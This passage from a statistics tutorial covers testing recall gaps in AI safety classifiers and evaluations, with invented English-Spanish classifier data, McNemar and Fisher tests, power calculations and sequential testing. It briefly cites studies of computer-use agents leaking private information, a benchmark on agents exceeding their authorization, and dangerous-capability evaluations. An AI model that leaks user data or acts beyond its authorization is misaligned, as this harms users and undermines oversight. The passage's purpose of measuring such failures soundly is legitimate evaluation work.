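The interval also depends on what counts as a catch, and if any alarm counted, the Wilson interval would be 43.6% to 97.0%. The interval does not account for how the test records were selected. The test set contained only records that two language models had labelled the same way, and the models' disagreements were concentrated at the border of the suspicious class. The six remaining records may therefore be clearer cases than the suspicious documents a deployed detector would process.

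## Is a difference in recall larger than chance would produce?

The right test for a recall gap depends on whether both figures come from the same positives. In the invented example, the 30 English requests and the 24 Spanish ones are different requests, and the Spanish set may happen to be harder. Other evaluations give the same positives to two systems, or to one system under two conditions, such as each request in its original wording and in translation. A request that is hard for one system or condition is then usually hard for the other, so luck in the choice of requests affects the gap less.

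### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Readers often treat any overlap between two confidence intervals as a sign that there is no real difference. In the invented example, the English and Spanish Wilson intervals overlap by nearly 14 points.

This check is too strict. Suppose the two intervals only just touched. Recall could then be equal only if the English result was unusually lucky and the Spanish result unusually unlucky in the same test, which is much less likely than either one alone. In the formula that Bowyer and colleagues give for two independent samples, the standard error of a difference is

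√(SE₁² + SE₂²),

which is always smaller than SE₁ + SE₂. If both standard errors are equal, a gap is significant once it reaches 2.77 of them, but the intervals keep overlapping until it reaches 3.92. Two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p value of about 0.006.

Suppose the developer had twice as much data in the same proportions, with 54 of 60 English requests caught and 36 of 48 Spanish ones. The intervals would be 79.9% to 95.3% and 61.2% to 85.1%, which still overlap by about five points. But a 95% interval for the difference itself would run from 0.7 to 29.8 points, which excludes zero. Overlap between two intervals is therefore inconclusive, although a gap between them is good evidence of a difference.

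### Newcombe's interval for the difference

Robert Newcombe described a simple way to get an interval for the difference in 1998. It combines the two Wilson intervals. If the recalls are r₁ and r₂, and their Wilson intervals run from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂, the limits are

lower = (r₁ − r₂) − √((r₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − r₂)²)

upper = (r₁ − r₂) + √((u₁ − r₁)² + (r₂ − l₂)²).

The lower limit covers the possibility that the test overstated English recall and understated Spanish recall, so it uses the distance down from the English figure and up from the Spanish one. The upper limit does the reverse.

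| Invented data, in percentage points | Lower limit | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English distance | 90 − 74.4 = 15.6 | 96.5 − 90 = 6.5 |
| Spanish distance | 88.0 − 75 = 13.0 | 75 − 55.1 = 19.9 |
| Square root of the summed squares | 20.3 | 20.9 |
| Limit for the gap | 15 − 20.3 = −5.3 | 15 + 20.9 = 35.9 |

The true gap could plausibly be anything from 5 points in favour of Spanish to 36 points in favour of English. The data are compatible with both equal recall and a gap twice the observed size.

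Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the textbook interval for a difference contained the true value far too rarely in small samples. They consider Newcombe's interval better but harder to implement, and recommend a Bayesian interval instead. To compute it, software draws thousands of plausible values for each recall, subtracts one from the other, and reports the middle 95% of the differences.

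The same draws also give the probability that one recall is higher than the other. With uniform priors, the invented data give a 92% probability that recall is higher in English. This figure depends on a prior that treats the two recalls as unrelated, even though it sounds stronger than an interval that includes zero. Two numbers drawn at random between 0% and 100% differ by 33 points on average, so the expected gap under this prior is large before any data are included. A developer who expected the classifier to work about equally well in both languages should use a prior that links the two recalls, which would pull the estimated gap towards zero.

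### Fisher's exact test

The classifier missed nine of the 54 unsafe requests. Fisher's exact test holds that total fixed and calculates how likely each split between the languages would be if language made no difference. Any nine of the 54 requests would then be equally likely to be the missed ones. There are about 5.3 billion ways to choose nine requests from 54. Three English misses can be chosen in 4,060 ways and six Spanish ones in 134,596 ways, which makes about 546 million combinations, or 10.3% of the total.

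| English misses | Spanish misses | English recall minus Spanish recall | Probability if recall is equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | +37.5 points | 0.02% |
| 1 | 8 | +30 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 7 | +22.5 | 2.8% |
| **3** | **6** | **+15** | **10.3%** |
| 4 | 5 | +7.5 | 21.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 28.5% |
| 6 | 3 | −7.5 | 22.6% |
| 7 | 2 | −15 | 10.6% |
| 8 | 1 | −22.5 | 2.6% |
| 9 | 0 | −30 | 0.3% |

The usual two-sided p value is the total probability of all results that are no more likely than the observed one. Here those results are the first four rows and the last two, and their probabilities add up to 0.16.

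Seven English misses and two Spanish ones would also produce a 15-point gap, in the other direction, but the test leaves this result out because its probability is 10.6%, just above the 10.3% cutoff. Another version of the test doubles the probability for the observed direction and gives a p value of 0.27. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, prefer methods that allow the same risk of error in each direction, as doubling does, because people usually want to know which group is higher, not just whether they differ. They also warn that R and SAS, two common statistics programs, calculate the p value by the first version and the confidence interval by the second, so the p value and the interval can contradict each other.

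Fisher's test is conservative, meaning it reports false differences less often than its cut-off allows and therefore misses more real ones. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* attributes this mainly to the small number of possible results. Nine misses can be split between the two languages in only ten ways, and none of them gives a p value between 0.033 (eight English misses) and 0.062 (two). A cut-off of 0.05 therefore works like a cut-off of 0.033. If true recall were 83% in both languages and the number of misses varied from one evaluation to the next, Fisher's test would report a difference only about 3% of the time.

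This caution can change the verdict. With twice the data in the same proportions, Newcombe's interval excludes zero, but Fisher's p value is 0.067.

Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 proof that Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with very pessimistic priors. In the invented example, those priors have the same effect as adding one miss in English and one catch in Spanish. They raise the probability that Spanish recall is truly higher than English recall from 8% to 14%.

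### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

The developer fixed the number of positives in each language in advance, but not the total number of misses, which turned out to be nine. Unconditional tests let that total vary. With 30 and 24 positives, there are then 31 × 25 = 775 possible results instead of ten, so the p value can take many more values and the chance of wrongly finding a difference can get closer to the test's cut-off.

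George Barnard proposed the first such test in 1945. In the common modern version, software ranks all 775 results by the size of the gap relative to its standard error. It then assumes some shared recall, such as 80%, and adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one. Since the shared recall is unknown, the software repeats this for every value from 0% to 100% and reports the largest total.

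Boschloo's test, from 1970, works the same way but ranks the results by their Fisher p values. Its p value is never larger than Fisher's, so it detects at least as many real differences while keeping the same limit on the rate of false positives. For the invented data, the p value is between 0.12 and 0.16, so the gap still isn't significant.

Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025), in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, argue that researchers should use Fisher's test less. In a US registry of clinical trials, they found it in 25% to 30% of the analyses that compared two groups on yes-or-no or categorical outcomes. Their alternative uses an optimiser to choose which results to call significant. Each possible result adds some power but uses up some of the permitted false-positive rate, and the optimiser picks the set with the most power on average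 that stays within that rate. In their calculations, this one-sided test had up to 35% more power than Fisher's. It takes less than two hours to compute for trials of up to about 300 people, which would cover most comparisons of small subgroups.

Defenders of Fisher's test reply that the total number of misses gives almost no information about which group did better, so a test should hold it fixed. Unconditional tests can also behave oddly. In an example from Fay and Hunsberger, one group has five successes in nine and the other seven in seven, and an unconditional test gives a p value of 0.0496. An eighth success in the second group adds data and leaves the gap unchanged, yet it raises the p value to 0.0510. Baas and colleagues note that an unconditional test with a badly chosen ranking can have less power than Fisher's.

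Fay and Hunsberger recommend Fisher's test with a matching interval for speed, and an unconditional test similar to Boschloo's for more power. They also accept the mid-p value, a shortcut that counts only half the probability of the observed result, when a strict guarantee isn't essential. The developer should choose the test before anyone sees the data, because a borderline difference may be significant by one method and not by another.

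### McNemar's test for the same positives

Suppose the developer builds a new version of the classifier and runs both versions on the same 24 unsafe Spanish requests. These data are also invented and separate from the earlier results.

| Invented data | Old version caught it | Old version missed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New version caught it | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| New version missed it | 1 | 3 | 4 |
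| Total | 16 | 8 | 24 |

The new version's recall is 20 out of 24 (83%) and the old version's is 16 out of 24 (67%). The 15 requests that both caught and the three that both missed give no evidence about which version is better. The other six are discordant pairs, requests that only one version caught. The new version caught five of them and the old version caught one, so the 16.7-point gap in recall is (5 − 1)/24.

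McNemar's exact test treats each discordant pair as a coin toss, because each version is equally likely to win if neither is better. Six tosses have 64 possible outcomes, and the old version wins at most once in seven of them. Doubling 7/64 to allow for a gap in either direction gives a p value of 14/64, or 0.22. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives 0.32 for 20 of 24 against 16 of 24.

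The comparison is fair only if both versions wrongly flag about the same share of safe requests, because every discordant pair would favor a version that flagged everything.

With D discordant pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p value is 2 × (1/2)^D, which occurs when the same version detects the positive in every one of those pairs. This is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six, so this test cannot give a p value below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant pairs, however many positives there are.

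| Fewest discordant pairs needed for p below 0.05 | Pairs won by the weaker system |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 |
| 15 | 3 |
| 17 | 4 |
| 20 | 5 |

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against ever using the exact version of McNemar's test because it is too conservative. They calculated how often five versions of the test would falsely indicate a difference in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. With 10 to 30 pairs and a 5% cut-off, the exact version did so less than 1% of the time on average, and the mid-p version about 2% of the time. The mid-p version's rate did not exceed 5% in any scenario, though it is not guaranteed to stay within that limit.

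One example is a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed overreactive airways and one child's airways recovered, which gives an exact p value of 0.070 and a mid-p value of 0.039. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 guide to assessing medical AI, says that researchers often prefer mid-p for small and medium samples.

For the two versions of the classifier, the mid-p value is 8/64, or 0.125, which is still far from significant. The mid-p test can reach significance with five discordant pairs, but only if all five favor the same system.

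Pairing can also help compare languages. If the developer had translators produce a Spanish version of each English request, it could compare the classifier's results within each pair to see whether it handles the same content worse in Spanish. This wouldn't show whether recall is lower on the requests Spanish speakers actually send, which may differ in topic and style.

### The smallest difference a paired test can detect

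If neither system is better, each discordant pair moves the gap by one positive in a random direction. The standard error of the gap is then √D/n, where n is the number of positives. A gap has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and 80% power requires another 0.84, so

minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √D/n.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) applies this formula to AI systems that answer questions about videos. In one comparison on 200 questions, the two methods disagreed on 35, so the minimum detectable difference was 2.8 × √35/200, or 8.3 points. Researchers usually report gains of only 1 to 5 points for such methods.

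Lin also had results for all 900 questions in the benchmark, where one method led a second by 1.2 points. When Lin drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions each, the second method led in 36% of them.

For the two versions of the classifier, the formula gives 2.8 × √6/24, or 28.6 points. But if the versions disagree on a quarter of the positives, their recall can differ by at most 25 points, even if one version is right in every disagreement. The formula is an approximation and becomes less accurate with so few pairs, but an exact calculation leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose the new version catches everything the old one does, plus another quarter of all unsafe requests. With 24 positives, the exact test can detect this improvement only if there are at least six discordant pairs, which would happen just 58% of the time.

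Fagerland and colleagues calculated how many pairs the mid-p test needs for 80% power, averaged over a range of conditions. A 35-point difference required 24 pairs, a 25-point difference 43, and a 15-point difference 104. They warn against using these averages to plan a study, because the number of pairs needed depends heavily on how often the two systems disagree.

### Three chatbots and 50 emergencies

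*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on the same 150 questions about breathing problems. Doctors rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Fifty of the questions were high-risk. ChatGPT under-triaged four of these, meaning it advised less urgent care than the patient needed. Gemini under-triaged eight and Grok 11, and the reported p value is 0.035.

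All 50 high-risk questions describe a patient who needs immediate emergency care, so all 50 are positives. The researchers filled a quota of 50 questions for each of three risk levels, and they describe the set as a stress test that doesn't reflect what patients usually ask. Experts wrote 50 of the 150 questions, and the rest came from public sources. The failure rates of 8%, 16% and 22% therefore apply to this selection of emergencies and may differ for real ones.

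Because every chatbot answered the same questions, Xiao and colleagues used Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to three or more systems. The evidence for a difference depends on this pairing, since an ordinary chi-squared test would have given a p value of 0.15 if the three results had come from separate sets of 50 questions.

Cochran's Q also depends only on the questions where the systems disagree. For three systems with 4, 8 and 11 failures, it simplifies to

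Q = (3 × (4² + 8² + 11²) − 23²)/D = 74/D,

where D is now the number of questions that at least one chatbot failed and at least one did not. A p value of 0.035 means that D was 11. In the same 50 questions, the chatbots made 4, 7 and 11 major safety errors, which also gives 74/D. But the reported p value for those errors is 0.085, because the chatbots disagreed on 15 questions instead of 11. Almost identical failure counts gave one result below 0.05 and one above it, purely because the failures overlapped differently.

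The test shows only that the three chatbots probably don't all have the same failure rate. It doesn't identify which ones differ, and Xiao and colleagues did not compare pairs of chatbots on this outcome. The published figures do rule out a significant difference for two of the three pairs. ChatGPT and Gemini differ by four failures, so the smallest possible exact p value is 0.125, which would require Gemini to have failed every question that ChatGPT failed, leaving four discordant pairs. Gemini and Grok differ by three failures, so their p value is at least 0.25.

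ChatGPT and Grok differ by seven. Since the three chatbots disagreed on only 11 questions, there are three possibilities.

| Only ChatGPT failed | Only Grok failed | Exact p value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.065 |

With three pairs of chatbots to compare, only the first possibility would remain statistically significant after the correction the researchers applied to their main outcome. The observed gap for this pair is 14 points, which is below the minimum detectable difference of 15 to 19 points, depending on the overlap.

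The counts are also inconsistent. The chatbots gave acceptable advice on urgency in 42, 36 and 31 of the 50 emergencies. Adding the under-triaged answers still leaves 4, 6 and 8 answers unaccounted for. These can't have been too cautious, because no advice is more urgent than going to the emergency department now. The only other category is answers with no clear recommendation, but the paper reports 2, 3 and 6 of those across all 150 questions.

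An unclear answer may leave a patient in an emergency no safer than a falsely reassuring one. If everything except acceptable advice counts as a failure, the failure totals are 8, 14 and 19. The exact p value for ChatGPT's lead over Grok would then be between 0.001 and 0.007, however many failures the two share, which is strong evidence if the counts are right.

The low-risk and high-risk sets contain different questions, so comparing one chatbot across risk levels calls for the methods for separate groups. ChatGPT's answers were clinically acceptable for 48 of the 50 low-risk questions and 39 of the 50 high-risk ones. The two Wilson intervals overlap slightly, but Newcombe's interval for the 18-point difference runs from 5 to 32 points.

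## How large a difference could the test have detected?

In the invented example, the 15-point gap between English and Spanish recall had a p value of 0.16. This nonsignificant result is some evidence that the true gap is smaller than 15 points if the test would usually detect a gap that large, but very weak evidence if the test would usually miss it.

Suppose the true recalls are r₁ and r₂. Then

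power = probability that p ≤ α = 1 − β

where p is the p value, α is the cut-off for significance (0.05 here, two-sided), and β is the probability of missing the gap. Power depends on the two recalls, the number of positives in each subgroup, the cut-off and the choice of test. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means accepting that they will miss a real gap one time in five.

### How many positives a comparison needs

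As in a paired test, 80% power requires a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. (The 0.84 is there because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre.) For separate subgroups, solving for the number of positives gives

n = [zα × √(2m(1 − m)) + zβ × √(r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂))]² / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here n is the number of positives in each subgroup, r₁ and r₂ are the assumed true recalls, and m is their average. The constants are zα = 1.96 for a two-sided 5% cut-off and zβ = 0.84 for 80% power. The first square root uses m because the significance test assumes that the two subgroups have equal recall.

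For recalls of 90% and 75%, m is 82.5%. The two terms in the square brackets are 1.053 and 0.443, which add up to 1.497. Squaring that and dividing by 0.15² gives 99.5, so each subgroup needs 100 positives.

| True recalls | Positives per subgroup | With continuity correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 60% | 32 | 38 |
| 90% and 75% | 100 | 113 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 | 219 |
| 90% and 85% | 686 | 726 |

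With about 30 positives in each subgroup, a test can reliably detect only a recall gap as large as 90% versus 60%. Halving the gap roughly triples the number of positives needed, with or without the continuity correction. The correction accounts for recall changing in steps and better estimates the sample size that Fisher's exact test requires.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a version of this formula for two language models that answer the same questions. Miller suggests using it to decide whether an evaluation is worth running. In one example, detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 questions. Detecting the same difference between separate subgroups, with recalls of 90% and 87%, would require about 1,770 positives in each.

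Researchers often didn't check how large a difference their test could detect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks. On the three smallest GLUE test sets scored by accuracy, the average improvement papers reported was smaller than the minimum detectable difference at 80% power. The smallest set had 147 examples and a minimum detectable difference of 5.3 points, but papers claiming a new record on it reported an average gain of 1.7 points.

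Rare outcomes need much larger samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that detecting a fall in a model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model. The eight test suites it examined had 250 to 2,100 prompts and 15% to 59% power.

### Power with 30 and 24 positives

When the subgroups differ in size, the standard error of the gap is

√(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂).

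If the true recalls are 90% in English and 75% in Spanish, the standard error of the gap is √(0.0030 + 0.0078), or 10.4 points. An observed gap would have to reach 1.96 × 10.4, or 20.4 points, to be significant. When the true gap is 15 points, about 30% of samples reach that threshold, so the power is about 30%.

Card and colleagues recommend the more general method of generating thousands of datasets with known true values, running the planned test on each, and counting the significant results. For two small subgroups, simulation is unnecessary because a computer can check all 775 possible results and add up the exact probabilities of the significant ones. This gives Fisher's test a power of 24%, so the developer would miss a true 15-point gap about three times out of four.

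With these sample sizes and an English recall of 90%, the minimum detectable difference is about 33 points by the normal approximation, so Spanish recall would have to be as low as 57% to meet that threshold.

The smaller subgroup limits the power. If recall is similar in both subgroups, n₁ and n₂ positives give about the same power as 2n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) positives in each. For 30 English and 24 Spanish positives, that is 26.7. Raising the English number to 300 would increase it to 44.4, and adding more English positives could never raise it above 48, twice the Spanish number. Even if the developer knew that English recall was exactly 90%, an exact test on 24 Spanish positives would have at most a 58% chance of detecting a Spanish recall of 75%. These calculations don't use safe requests, so labeling more of them wouldn't increase the power.

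In their audit of synthetic patient data, Roy and colleagues divided patients in 15 ways and calculated a minimum detectable difference for each from the number of positives in the smallest group. They measured disparity as the larger of the gap in recall and the gap in false positive rates. For age, the smallest group had about 30 positives and the minimum detectable difference was 33 points. The observed gap of 11 points was not significant for any of 16 diseases, but Roy and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that the model works equally well at all ages. When they divided patients by both race and insurance, the smallest group had about three positives and the formula gave 102 points, which is larger than any possible gap.

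A gap can be significant even when it is smaller than the minimum detectable difference, as was true of seven of the 15 divisions for every disease. A gap is significant at 1.96 standard errors, while the minimum detectable difference is about 2.8 standard errors, so a gap about 70% as large as the minimum detectable difference can be significant. The audit's measure also includes false positive rates, which depend on the much larger number of patients without the disease.

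The audit's planning table is inconsistent. For 8,000 people per group, it lists both 73% power to detect a 5-point gap and a minimum detectable difference of 1.6 points. A test with 80% power to detect a 1.6-point gap would almost always detect a 5-point gap. Under the audit's formula, detecting a 5-point gap requires about 1,320 positives per group. The listed power would roughly fit that formula if the 8,000 people included everyone in the group and only about one in seven had the disease.

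Another common mistake is to use a one-group formula when comparing two groups. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested whether AI agents that operate a computer leak private information. It lists a minimum detectable difference of 23.4 points for a subgroup of 24 scenarios. That figure is correct for comparing the subgroup with a fixed, known rate, but the same method gives about 30 points for comparing two separate subgroups of 24. The paper treats comparisons between its subgroups as descriptive only, however.

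### Why significant gaps from small tests are too large

With 30 English and 24 Spanish positives, the smallest gap that can be significant under Fisher's test is 16.7 points, which occurs when recall is 30 out of 30 in English and 20 out of 24 in Spanish. If the true gap is 15 points, any significant observed gap will be larger than the true one.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two kinds of error that become common when power is low. A Type M error is a significant result that has the wrong magnitude, and a Type S error is one that has the wrong sign, such as reporting higher recall in Spanish when true recall is higher in English. The table below shows how often Fisher's test would make these errors with 30 and 24 positives, calculated from the exact probabilities.

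| True Spanish recall (English is 90%) | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Significant gaps in the wrong direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (30-point gap) | 69% | 36 points | under 0.1% |
| 75% (15-point gap) | 24% | 28 points | under 0.1% |
| 85% (5-point gap) | 5% | 23 points | 4% |
| 88% (2-point gap) | 3% | 22 points | 16% |

Statistically significant observed gaps would average more than 20 points whether the true gap was 2 points or 15, so their size is weak evidence of how large the true gap is.

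Gelman and Carlin give formulas for the normal approximation. If D is the true gap and s its standard error,

power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s) + Φ(−1.96 − D/s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. The last term is the probability of a significant result in the wrong direction, and dividing it by the power gives the Type S error rate. A simulation gives the average exaggeration. At 80% power, significant results exaggerate the true effect by only 12% on average. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10%.

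A study of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a girl (p = 0.015). Other research suggested a true difference well below 1 point. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result from a study of that size would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and exaggerate the difference 25-fold on average.

Gelman and Carlin argue that low power makes a significant result from a small study less convincing, though some researchers find such a result more impressive because the study overcame low power. If another team found a significant 25-point gap with 30 and 24 positives, and evidence from other languages suggested that gaps are usually around 5 points, the best guess for the true gap would be far below 25 points.

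Choosing a realistic true gap in recall is the difficult part. Gelman and Carlin recommend estimating it from outside evidence and trying a range of values. For a classifier, that evidence could come from earlier versions or larger tests in other languages. They advise against using the smallest gap that would matter in practice, because the true gap may be much smaller.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026) questions whether these calculations help anyone design a study or interpret its results. For wrong signs, it recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum instead of whether it differs from zero. For exaggeration, it recommends correcting the estimate for bias or reporting the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that would be significant. In the invented example, with 27 of 30 English requests caught, Spanish recall would have to be 16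 out of 24 or lower for the difference to be significant. The critical gap is 23.3 points, and calculating it doesn't require a guess about the true gap.

The blog post *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool* (2025) reports that Gelman has since described Type S and M error calculations as having "rhetorical value" and said he would not use them in practice. It notes that the 2014 paper recommended them more strongly. The calculations still explain why a published gap from a small test often shrinks when someone repeats the test.

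*SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents stay within what they are authorized to do, advises caution about gaps that are significant but below the minimum detectable difference. Such gaps are common even when a test works as planned, occurring in about 30% of tests if the true gap equals the minimum detectable difference. But the caution is reasonable, because if the true gap is much smaller, a significant result will probably exaggerate it.

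### Power calculated from the observed gap

The 30% power above assumes true recalls of 90% and 75%, the same recalls the developer observed. This calculation is useful for planning another test but adds nothing for interpreting this one's result.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001) showed in *The Abuse of Power* that the p value completely determines observed power, which is the power a test would have if the true effect equalled the observed one. In a standard two-sided test with a normal distribution, a p value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, and a p value of 0.15 always gives about 30%, whether the test had 24 positives or 24,000.

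Using observed power to interpret a nonsignificant result also leads to a contradiction. People who do this treat a nonsignificant result as better evidence of no difference when observed power is high. Suppose one test has a p value of 0.06 and another has 0.60, so their observed powers are about 47% and 8%. By that reasoning, the first test is better evidence of equal recall, even though its data fit equal recall less well.

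*Capable but Careless* reports "retrospective power" of at least 99.7% for four comparisons, all calculated from the observed differences. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked information in 14% of simulated tasks and 43% of tasks that it carried out in working apps. The reported power matches a sample of 50 tasks, but the 43% comes from only 14 tasks, six of which had leaks. With the actual sample sizes, the same calculation gives roughly 60%, though even this figure adds no information beyond the p value because it is calculated from the observed difference.

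The true gap can also be larger than the minimum detectable difference, even when the test finds nothing significant. The invented test had a minimum detectable difference of about 33 points and found nothing significant, but Newcombe's interval extends to 36 points. Hoenig and Heisey give an example in which the 95% confidence interval includes a value that, if true, would have had a 97% chance of producing a significant result. They recommend using the interval to see which differences the data rule out.

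A researcher who wants to show that a difference in recall is negligible can use an equivalence test. The researcher chooses the largest difference that would be negligible, such as 5 points. For a test at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −5 and +5 points. More data make this easier to achieve if recall really is similar.

*The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) argues that power calculated after a study isn't automatically invalid. This is compatible with the objection to observed power, because the calculation doesn't have to use the effect size the study observed. If a 10-point gap would change a decision, it is sensible to ask at any time whether 30 and 24 positives could have detected it. The answer describes the test's design, so readers still need the confidence interval to see what the data show.

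### Finding more positives

The developer could search for more unsafe Spanish requests instead of relying on a random sample. This approach, called enrichment, increases the power to compare recall, but it makes unsafe requests more common in the test set than in real use.

Adding unsafe requests to the test set distorts the classifier's precision, which is the share of flagged requests that are unsafe. Suppose the classifier caught 45 unsafe requests in the invented test set and wrongly flagged 49 of the 4,946 safe ones. Its precision was 45 out of 94, or 48%. If the developer adds 200 unsafe requests and the classifier catches 167 of them, precision rises to 212 out of 261, or 81%. The classifier hasn't changed, and in real use about half its alarms would still be false.

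The developer can estimate precision in real use with

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of real requests that are unsafe, r is recall, and f is the false positive rate. An enriched test set can't supply π, which has to come from a random sample or from records of how the developer selected the requests.

Enrichment also distorts recall if the search finds mostly obvious cases. Suppose a keyword search of 100,000 unlabeled Spanish requests marks 2,000 as suspicious. Reviewers label all 2,000 and find 150 unsafe requests, of which the classifier catches 120, for a recall of 80%. They also label a random 2,000 of the other 98,000 and find one unsafe request, which the classifier missed. Because they labeled only one in 49 of those requests, that one miss implies about 49 in total, and estimated recall falls to 120 out of 199, or 60%. With two misses in the sample, the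 estimate would be 48%. The 151 unsafe requests therefore give a much less precise estimate of overall recall than 151 positives from a random sample would.

### Dividing the effort between subgroups

For a fixed total number of positives, the standard error of the recall difference is smallest when the number in each subgroup is proportional to √(r(1 − r)), where r is that subgroup's recall. This means taking more positives from the subgroup whose recall is closer to 50%.

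| English positives | Spanish positives | Standard error of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 6 | 18.2 points |
| 30 | 24 | 10.4 points |
| 27 | 27 | 10.1 points |
| 22 | 32 | 10.0 points |

These figures again assume recalls of 90% and 75%. An equal split is almost as good as the best one and doesn't require guessing the recalls in advance. A random sample of mostly English traffic might give a split like the one in the first row, which is much worse. If Spanish positives cost more to find than English ones, the best ratio of Spanish to English positives falls by a factor of the square root of their relative cost. At four times the cost, the best ratio is half what it would be at equal cost.

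Pooling the subgroups also increases power, but it tests the average difference, which can be small even when the difference in one condition is large. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of whether emotional narratives affect rule-based decisions, could detect only differences of about 44 points or more with 20 runs per condition. Across all 14,618 runs, it could detect differences of about 2 points.

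### Stopping early

A sequential test lets the developer check the results as they come in and stop once they are clear. Repeating an ordinary test doesn't work, because each check is another chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the overall false positive rate is about 14%.

The sequential probability ratio test avoids this by setting its stopping rules in advance. Suppose the developer knows that English recall is 90% and wants to know whether Spanish recall is also 90% or only 75%. After each unsafe Spanish request, the developer updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if recall is 75% divided by their probability if it is 90%. The ratio starts at 1. Each miss multiplies it by 0.25/0.10, or 2.5, and each catch multiplies it by 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83.

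For a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, the developer would stop and conclude that recall is 75% if the likelihood ratio reached 16, or that it is 90% if the ratio fell to 0.21. Six misses and 18 catches give a ratio of 9.2, so a test that hadn't already stopped would continue. Another miss at that point would lead the developer to conclude that recall is 75%, but concluding that it is 90% would take 21 catches in a row.

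By standard approximations, this test would need about 20 Spanish positives on average, while a fixed-size test would need about 33. A single run can still need more than 33, and the requests must come in random order. The saving matters most when each case is expensive to label or run, such as when an expert must attempt a long task.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) applies this method to claims that an AI model can't do something dangerous. The paper uses a one-sided test of whether the model's true success rate is below a safety threshold. When the capability is absent, the sequential version of the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a test with a fixed number of trials and the same guarantees.

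The exact test for a fixed number of trials calculates how likely so few successes would be if the true rate were at the threshold. With a threshold of 5%, a model that never succeeds passes after 59 trials. But "absent" in practice often means rare, and a model with a true success rate of 1% would succeed at least once in 59 trials about 45% of the time. The evaluators then couldn't claim that its rate is below 5%, even though it is. With more trials, a model can pass despite a few successes.

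| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

The same numbers apply to a classifier that must miss fewer than 5% of positives, with misses in place of successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also reanalyzed published evaluations that had reported no dangerous capability. Several widely cited ones had too little power to support that conclusion at the thresholds their policy claims imply.

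## What happens to recall when many examples have the same score?

All the comparisons of English and Spanish recall so far used a threshold of 7. Moving the threshold changes recall. Examples with the same score are tied, and no threshold can separate them, so moving the threshold past a score that many examples share changes all of their outcomes at once.

### Where ties come from

Many detectors are language models prompted to give a rating, and they use only a few of the numbers available. In *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, Song and Lee (2026) had four models rate 69,634 segments of surveillance video for how anomalous or dangerous they were. On a scale from 0.0 to 9.0 in steps of 0.1, the models used an average of 13.5 of the 91 possible ratings. On a scale with 51 ratings, they used 8.8.

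*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how often two chatbot answers to the same prompt got the same score. The answers came from two standard collections, RewardBench and MT-Bench. Two language models rated each answer separately, and the score was the rating to which the model gave the highest probability.

| Share of pairs with tied scores | Scale of 1 to 9 | Scale of 1 to 99 |
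| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 21% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 35% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 45% | 26% |

A scale with 11 times as many possible ratings reduced Llama's ties but not GPT-4o's. One reason is that models tend to give round numbers. When GPT-4o explained its reasoning before rating an MT-Bench answer from 1 to 99, it gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 3.6% each, and the numbers next to them only 0.2% each.

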